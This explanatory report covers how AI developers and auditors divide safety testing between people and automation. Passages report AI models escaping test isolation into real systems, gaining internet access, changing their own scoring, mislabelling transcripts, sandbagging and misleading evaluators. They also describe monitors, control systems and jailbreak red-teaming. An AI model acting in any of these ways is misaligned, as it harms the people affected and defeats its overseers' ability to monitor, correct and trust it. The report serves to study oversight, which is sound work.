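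Judges graded the reports by hand because each one was an argument. They had to decide whether the flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. McGregor and colleagues compare the grading to a small peer review. Some reports contained claims that their own data did not support. Automated scoring was available, but it "proved more confusing than useful". However, the organisers put the event together in three months with borrowed software, so this is weak evidence against automated grading in general.

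The main dispute was over whether a single successful jailbreak counted as a flaw. The judges thought it didn't, since any model that responds partly at random will sometimes fail. One participant, a security engineer, kept submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. The judges then created a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants responded with so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped awarding the $50 prize for them at the end of the first day. The engineer was frustrated again, but learned to demonstrate systematic failures and finished with $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out.

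Judges also had to decide whether particular responses were harmful. That could depend on why the user wanted the information, and material that is illegal or taboo in one country may be acceptable in another. Sometimes it was unclear which part of the system had failed. OLMo worked with a separate safety model, WildGuard, which was supposed to stop harmful exchanges. During the event the judges discovered that the organisers had connected the two more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo again, with an added instruction to refuse, rather than simply blocking the response. Many of the reported flaws were partly due to this arrangement.

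Another participant, a policy researcher, asked OLMo for legal advice because its model card claimed that it supported all common uses. The advice was wrong. The judges accepted the report and amended the card to exclude legal advice. An attacker trained to break safeguards would have had no reason to look for this flaw, because finding it depended on reading the card and noticing that its claim covered legal advice. The amendment warns careful users, but it did not itself change the model's behavior.

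The testers were outsiders, but the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. So people did both the testing and the grading, and the developer kept much of the control over what counted as a flaw.

### What automation does to the testers

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) worry about what happens to these human skills if companies automate mainly to save time and money. They compare red teaming with content moderation, which means removing harmful posts. Many moderators left and some sued after platforms automated part of that work and expected them to keep up with a faster system without more support.

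Zhang and colleagues are concerned first about skill, because a company that treats testers' time as a cost to minimise has little reason to help testers become experts. They would prefer tools that train newcomers on gradually more disturbing material, or that produce variations on an expert's prompt. They are also concerned about agency, meaning testers' power to shape the work and make real decisions. A tool that hides disturbing material can protect testers but leave them unable to oversee the results. In content moderation, tools that wrongly flagged acceptable posts also gave people more to review. One compromise would be to show realistic images in an artistic style, so testers could recognise the content with less distress.

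They argue by analogy and do not measure testers' skill before and after automation. *AURA* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covered red teamers, moderators and data labellers. It raises but does not settle the question of whether automation meant to protect these workers also undermines their skills.

There is better evidence that testers need relief. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 practitioners in China, most of whom described companies that offered no formal psychological support. At one company, men who found AI-generated pornography distressing left the team or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the task to women. Automation could spare people some of this exposure, but one interviewee pointed out that someone must first label such material to train the tools. Of the 15 red teamers in the study, 11 had high hopes for automated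 tools but did not rely on them, often because the tools were inaccurate or did not fit their needs.

The same interviews show that using human testers does not guarantee good judgment. One tester worked through a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords to check whether a chatbot would repeat them, a task a script could do. Another recalled a manager hinting on the fifth day of a test that the red team should let the defenders win. Employers can also configure software to go easy on a product, but human testers may do so because they worry about their jobs and colleagues.

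### Dividing an audit between people and machines

Zhang and colleagues want a mixture of human and automated work, but do not specify who should do what. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the work into activities that AI performs alone (automated), those where AI suggests and a person decides (augmented), and those that people do without AI help (reserved). They based the division on earlier research and 15 meetings with three industry practitioners.

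| Activity | Division |
|---|---|
| Choosing attacks | Augmented |
| Reading responses and deciding what to try next | Reserved |
| Identifying failures | Augmented |
| Writing the report | Augmented |
| Combining findings from many audits | Automated |
| Deciding which findings matter | Reserved |

To test the system, 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, attacked a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. About half had the help first. One AI agent suggested attacks, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the reports. On average, students judged 4.0% of their attempts successful without help and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way.

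The help also raised the average number of attack strategies each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. But the students as a group had tried every strategy without it. Some of them found the suggestions limiting and began writing their own attacks in the same style. This matters because a main reason to recruit many testers is that they think differently.

The success rates are hard to interpret because students judged their own attacks, and in assisted attempts they saw the AI's assessment first. They rated 43% of assisted attempts as high or critical severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. Some of the rise in the success rate may therefore come from a change in how students judged their attacks. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts grade the conversations without knowing which attempts had AI help.

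Students often accepted the AI's output. When it flagged a failure, they recorded the same category of failure 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. One student admitted to not having "spent much time actually thinking about it". But the AI flagged failures in 275 of 310 assisted attempts, and students counted only 51 attempts as successful, so they must have left out at least 224 flagged attempts. They seem to have accepted the AI's labels and wording more readily than its judgment that a failure had occurred.

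Students with 12 minutes and nothing at stake may edit less than professionals who are accountable for a report. Even so, an activity labelled "augmented" can be close to automated in practice. The experiment also tested the AI help as a whole against no AI help, so it does not show that Park and colleagues divided the work between people and AI in the right way. Showing that would require testing other divisions, such as one in which AI also reads the responses and chooses the next attack.

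Park and colleagues then showed the results to four professional AI evaluators. One said that their job was now "to manage the red teaming agents". The evaluators wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix, and to know when the agent that suggests attacks had last been updated. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but human testing is hard to repeat, and their requests address that weakness. At DEF CON, a single jailbreak that could win $50 on the first day won nothing on the second.

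### Which claims have aged badly

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Much of the argument for human red teams also dates from 2024 or early 2025, when automated attackers were weaker.

Later results have weakened the claims about writing attacks most. Zhang and colleagues wrote that scalable automated methods rely on broad, predefined strategies and do not adapt their tactics to a particular system. GPT-Red learned to adapt in this way. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%, although the comparison was uneven. Bullwinkel and colleagues list designing attacks on whole systems among the tasks that need human creativity. GPT-Red's success against a working vending-machine agent weakens that claim too, at least where people have already chosen the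 goal.

The case for subject experts has held up better. In 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues still found that AI graders agreed no better than chance on advice in regulated fields such as finance. But as OpenAI pointed out in 2024, people need more knowledge to judge whether a response is dangerous as models become more capable. A general tester may already be no more useful than an AI grader on a question about virology, and there are few virologists to ask.

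Language is still a good reason to involve people, since the AI grader and the human annotators often disagreed in the ten-language exercise, especially in Japanese. Microsoft's results with Phi-3.5 do not contradict this, because they concern whether a model behaves safely in another language, not whether a grader can recognize safe behavior in that language.

None of these studies tested the claim that only people can judge emotional harm. A developer could give the same conversations with distressed users to clinicians, ordinary testers and AI graders, and see whose judgments best match what the users later say about how the conversations affected them. Until someone does this, a regulator has reason to keep people in this part of testing but little basis for choosing which people.

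## How OpenAI and Anthropic divide testing between people and machines

While regulators consider which tests need people, developers are already deciding for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine automated tests with human judgment and publish documents explaining how they use the results to make decisions. Each company writes its own rules, interprets them when a case is unclear, and decides when to bring in experts.

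### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

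OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model the framework covers. These tests measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but the framework does not include the scores. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company.

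If the group wants more evidence, it can then ask for a "deep dive", which brings in people and may involve red teaming by experts, laboratory studies or tests by an external evaluator. The group decides whether to request one, even when the automated results suggest that a model is close to Critical. OpenAI also mentions "periodic" deep dives to check that the automated tests work, but gives no schedule. If a model's scores stay below the preset levels, the group may conclude that the model is not dangerous enough to need further action.

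Experts may therefore never examine a capability that the automated tests miss, just as reviewers who read only flagged responses never see the failures that a grader missed. As a precaution, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. These steps help when a test underestimates a capability, but not when no test covers it.

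The advisory group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the decision. That person can accept whatever risk remains and can decide without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the board oversees the process. The board can reverse a decision, and nobody else in the company can overrule the chief executive. The advisory group's work is closer to advice than to human review, which requires the power to change or stop a decision.

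### Testing time cut from months to days

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published this version of the framework, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had sharply cut its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and other testers had recently had only days to evaluate models, and fewer resources than before, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months testers had for GPT-4 in 2023. It quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless", and reports that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

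OpenAI replied that it was still prioritising safety, through automated tools and tests on "near final" models. The framework explains that OpenAI relies on automated tests because it now releases models more often.

The reply is reasonable for automated tests, since software can run a large set of them in days. But a few days is too short for most laboratory studies, and a near-final model may differ from the one OpenAI releases. The framework sets no minimum time for automated tests or deep dives, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the human part of testing has shrunk. The report also has limits, because its sources were anonymous and testing time is only a rough guide to thoroughness, especially when software has taken over some of the work.

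### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into real computer systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that one case involved an unreleased OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic announced that its own models had entered real systems during tests.

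Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions.

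Anthropic found three of the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 old transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, in which a Claude model had broken into a real system in January, about seven months before Anthropic knew.

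Anthropic then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, which would take a person reading one a minute about 85 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 6% of the time, so the result makes a miss rate that high unlikely but does not rule it out. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so finding them again is weaker evidence that the search works.

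Before the tests began, someone needed to check that the models really had no internet access. That would probably have been a better remedy than having more people read transcripts. All four incidents came from one partner's misconfigured tests, so a correct check might have prevented all of them. The tests also needed live monitoring, with someone or something able to stop them. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic had relied mainly on isolating the models and later acknowledged that it should not have depended on one layer of defence.

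OpenAI's monitoring had gaps too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it had focused on its own staff's use of models and on its most advanced training runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

Hiring an outside tester does not guarantee supervision. Anthropic's outside partner built the faulty tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which is independent of Anthropic, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during the institute's tests.

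According to ITmedia, Anthropic now uses software that monitors tests for attempts to leave the test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. The software blocks these attempts, ends the test and alerts people. Anthropic also moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, which it checks for weaknesses by having its models try to break out. Outside partners must now check the isolation before a test, specify which targets and actions are allowed, and monitor the test live. Caroline Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026) that by November Anthropic had also paused many tests that give models internet access.

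Anthropic thinks that training may have contributed to the models' behaviour. In April 2026 it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had faults, including broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to escape its isolation, attack other systems and change its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously. The experiment concentrated the faulty environments, so it shows what they can cause but not how much they contributed to the four incidents. The result is still a reason for developers to have people check automated scoring as carefully in training as in safety tests.

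### What OpenAI changed after August 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert judgment. OpenAI used automated tests and experts together, which is how the framework was designed to work, and it acted before it was certain.

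On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Many projects involving Astra also had to meet stricter security requirements before work could resume. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait however long that took, Business Today reported.

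OpenAI also extended its monitoring with detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

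The rule about pausing is probably the most important change for human supervision. The new monitoring rule requires people to have a good reason to let the work continue, whereas under the April 2025 framework experts did not have to look further after a low automated score. This should reduce the effect of automation bias, although a team that receives many false alarms may start to dismiss them too quickly.

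In November, OpenAI added a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Control Room also blocks all jobs if it fails. An automated monitor can make the decision to intervene, as Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). When people decide instead, most of the delay will come from working out whether an alert is real, since stopping the job is fast.

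| | April 2025 framework | Practice since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Testing before release | Monitoring during training and tests as well |
| What brings people in | A request from the advisory group | Also a serious automated alert |
| What happens if people are unsure | The group can ask for more evidence | Staff are expected to pause the work |
| Who or what can stop it | Leadership or the board | Also staff on call and automated monitors |

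OpenAI changed its practice before it updated its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as the first model at that level and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its new practices. It does not seem to have published an updated version by early December. OpenAI (2026) had released a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet legal requirements, but described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach.

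The delay matters because the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August, OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under its new security requirements and paused the rest. That may satisfy the rule, but OpenAI wrote the rule and the security requirements, and judged whether the work met those requirements.

The September post proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised, evidence-backed argument about how risky an activity is. By November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. Raj does not say who approves them, so it is unclear how much human review the requirement adds.

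On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring began, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI credits an automated monitor with catching the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026). Isolation had failed again, but this time OpenAI did not have to search old records to find the incident.

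David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and later resigned. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), Robinson argues that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that the problem lies more in their culture than in particular rules. This is one person's judgment, but Robinson was close to the process by which OpenAI turns test results into public statements.

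### How Anthropic uses Claude in testing

Anthropic uses AI models at most stages of its safety tests. In December 2025 it released Bloom, a tool that generates sets of tests for any behaviour a researcher wants to measure. According to Anthropic's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*, Bloom does not require "ground-truth labels", meaning correct answers supplied in advance. This saves a great deal of human work, but people still have to do the labelling needed to check the grader.

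Models also run tests by playing the user. Anthropic recommends this in guidance from November 2026, because a fixed list of questions doesn't change with the tested model's answers. Business Standard (2026) describes an example in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question might look harmless on its own, so Anthropic judges the whole conversation and fails the model if any response is inappropriate.

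Other models grade the responses. Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance that these AI graders can miss harmful information and give higher scores to longer responses and to models from the same company. A grader may also pass a harmful response because it includes a warning, as happened in the ten-language exercise. Anthropic therefore recommends checking AI graders against human experts. It also wants experts to help decide what counts as a good response. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but would leave a user in crisis without help.

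A grader's preference for models from its own company is a particular problem when a Claude model helps to test its successor, because the new model will look safer than it is if the grader is too lenient. Using another company's grader may not be enough, since graders from different companies share many errors. People would still need to check the grader on the new model's own responses.

A grader might also mislabel responses deliberately. In a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial and high-stakes, so they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary grading. But a developer that uses one model's labels to train or approve the next needs a way to detect deliberate mislabelling. People who check a random sample could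 find it if it were frequent, but would probably miss a grader that mislabelled rarely and only where it mattered most.

Models still struggle with harder judgments. In August, Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. It is hard to say how poor that result is without knowing how often the researchers agreed with one another, but it gives little support for leaving such choices to a model.

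Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, brings the evidence together in an eight-claim argument about misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. One claim is that undiscovered, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, adversarial training experiments, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. It words the conclusions of these arguments more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

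Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a very strong one, but only if they do not all depend on the same assumption. If each generation of models can hide the same flaw, good experience with earlier models and good results for the current ones may both be misleading. Test scores cannot settle how far the arguments overlap, so someone has to judge that.

The report also includes a section on Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may notice gaps in an argument that people overlook, but the assessment is about Claude models, so Claude's review is not an independent check. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The behaviour that led to the change included misleading users and evaluators about the quality of work.

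Anthropic also disclosed lapses in its process, several of which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In one, agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic's grading put pressure on models' written reasoning. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful to the people or machines monitoring it for problems.

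### What METR could see

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

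A low rating that depends on limited capabilities becomes less reliable as models become more capable. Anthropic would need better evidence about how its models are inclined to behave, or better safeguards, to justify the same rating for a model that could do much more damage.

METR's reviewers could read the internal version of the risk report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone reading only the public report could not have reached that view.

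Even so, METR worked only from the internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They checked Anthropic's account of its tests but did not rerun the tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

METR had more access for its next review, which covered the use of AI to automate AI research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of its models' progress and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed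 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how unsure Anthropic was.

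Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their development. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's. METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

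OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Depending on the work, the evaluators can examine source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

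The terms leave OpenAI some control over what the outside evaluators publish. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

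### Why a passed test may prove little

Giving outside evaluators more access does not solve evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, evaluators who run the same test will get the same misleading result as the developer.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. By the rule of three, its true failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the limit rises to 1%. If it recognises every test, the tests put no useful limit on its failure rate, however many the developer runs.

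People can measure grading errors by labelling a sample of responses, but nobody can reliably tell which tests a model has recognised. The model sometimes mentions the test in its written reasoning, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". METR's March review of an earlier Anthropic report had already warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's alignment tests, according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur. OpenAI's framework covers a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under test than in real conditions. OpenAI plans either to find test methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. Assuming a limit is safer than relying on a misleading score, but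 it requires someone at OpenAI to choose the limit.

In Anthropic's four incidents, the models made the opposite mistake. They had been led to expect a simulation, and the company's early analysis suggests they explained away evidence that the systems were real. They then took reckless actions to complete their tasks. It is hard to know what they would have done if they had been sure that real people would be affected. A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can therefore make it look safer than it is or lead it to cause real harm.

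Evaluators therefore also need evidence that doesn't come from tests. Apollo plans to examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for working against their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Only the second depends mainly on how models behave in tests. Records of internal use are useful because they show the model doing real work, but the model may still detect that it is being watched, and any harm in the records has already happened.

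## Meta's automated risk reviews and the appeal to Ofcom

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, now uses software for most of the pre-launch product reviews that its staff used to do. This is the clearest case of machine review replacing human review, but product risk assessment is wider than model testing. The reviews cover how a new feature could go wrong once people use it, for example by exposing private data, harming children or spreading false information, and many such features contain no AI model.

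### From risk reviewers to a questionnaire

Until 2025, people carried out almost all of these reviews at Meta. Reviewers debated how a change could have unforeseen effects or be misused, and product teams could not release it until the reviewers approved. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported on internal documents that the US broadcaster NPR had obtained. They described a new process:

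1. The product team completes a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team checks that it has met the requirements, then launches.

People still review a project if it involves new risks or the product team wants more feedback. Human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether a project gets it.

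According to the documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. It was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Meta's headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data for the European Union. NPR reported no similar arrangement for the UK.

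The 90% is a share of assessments, many of which may concern minor changes. If the other 10% include every launch that could do serious harm, Meta has given up much less human judgment than the figure suggests. The effect of the change therefore depends mostly on how well Meta sorts its projects by risk.

### Two changes at once

Meta moved reviews from people to software and also moved control from a separate risk team to the teams that build the products, though it could have made either change without the other.

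| | Risk team controls the launch | Product team controls the launch |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the review** | Meta's old process | Self-assessment by hand |
| **Software does the review** | Automated review with a risk team's veto | Meta's new process in most cases |

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected mainly to the loss of separate reviewers, a concern that would apply even if Meta used no AI. Krieger told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks.

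Removing separate reviewers also makes the software less reliable, because its decision depends on the product team's answers. If a team does not realise that a feature could help adults find children's accounts, it will not mention this in the questionnaire, but a separate reviewer might think to ask about it.

A current employee close to the reviews defended human review, telling NPR that reviewers provide "the human perspective of how things can go wrong". Writing for EPIC, a US privacy group, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that an AI model trained on Meta's past approvals would copy the company's standards, and that AI cannot identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns.

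The claim about new risks is too strong, since the models in Microsoft's Clarity already suggest ways a planned product could fail. The argument about past approvals depends on how Meta built its system. Meta describes rules that people wrote in advance. Such rules would not copy old approvals in this way, but they would miss any risk the people who wrote them had not foreseen.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also describe a failure that putting people back in charge of reviews would not have prevented. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

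### Meta's case for automation

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It said it was also auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed that product teams would complete a questionnaire and receive an instant decision, but said Meta had looked for decisions it could write down ahead of time and have a system apply. For example, a new product might be checked against data deletion rules that people had written. A person would handle anything the system flagged or the rules did not cover.

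This fits NPR's report if a "risk decision" means writing the rule. But someone or something must also decide which rules apply to a product, and whether the product raises a problem that no rule covers. In the process NPR described, those decisions depend on the questionnaire, the software and the product team. Sherman also said the new process would cover youth protection and AI governance from the start. NPR had reported that Meta was only considering automation in those areas, among others. Many decisions in those two areas may well be low-risk, but Meta needs a reliable way to tell which ones.

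The more projects Meta checks in these audits, the more of the system's mistakes it is likely to find. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, says the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Suppose Meta automates 27,000 reviews and gets ten of them seriously wrong. If auditors check a random 5%, or 1,350 reviews, they have only a 40% chance of finding any of the ten. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 7,000. Meta could improve the odds by concentrating on riskier projects, if it can recognise them. In its reply to NPR, Meta did not give the number of audits or the errors they found.

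Meta published its fullest defence in March 2026, in an article by Protti, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*. Experts often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of this paperwork, finds the legal requirements that apply, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. It also tracks changes in hundreds of data protection laws. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", so that Meta can apply its standards reliably at scale.

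Some of these benefits are plausible. Different reviewers may treat similar products differently, and a problem is usually easier to fix before the code is finished. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automated systems could reduce duplicated work, though people still needed to check them. But when a rule is wrong, a consistent system repeats the mistake in every product the rule covers. Protti writes that the results are "clear" but gives no error rates from before or after the change.

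Protti also writes that in most cases AI does a "first pass" and experts double-check for accuracy, but does not specify whether they check every case or only a sample. Meta has kept more human review than NPR's report suggested if experts check every case, but if they check only a sample, most products could still launch without anyone outside the product team looking at them.

### Job cuts and the FTC settlement

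In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) quotes a memo from Protti that Business Insider had seen. Protti wrote that a more consistent and automated process had made compliance more accurate, and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". The memo did not include the number of jobs cut, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the reported total at more than 100.

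Radical Compliance, a blog about corporate compliance, pointed out that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI. Meta had also gone through several rounds of heavy hiring and layoffs since 2020, so AI may explain only some of the cuts.

Reviewers could have more time for difficult cases even after the cuts. If Meta halved its review staff but software handled 90% of their cases, reviewers could spend five times as long on each remaining case. But they may also have to audit the software, and Meta has not published the staffing or caseload figures needed to tell whether they have more time per case.

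The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, limits how far Meta can cut back. Current and former employees told NPR that Meta must review products for privacy because of an agreement it reached with the FTC in 2012. In 2019, Meta paid $5 billion to settle claims that it broke the agreement. According to Radical Compliance, it also accepted stricter privacy controls and independent audits every other year until 2039. The October cuts seem to have affected the teams responsible for meeting these terms.

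A duty to review products does not by itself determine whether a person or a machine reviews them. Independent auditors regularly examine Meta's privacy controls. But because the settlement concerns privacy, their audits offer little assurance about violent content or most other harms to children.

### The letter to Ofcom

British campaigners tried to get a clearer limit on automation. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. Both assessments must be "suitable and sufficient", and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the law.

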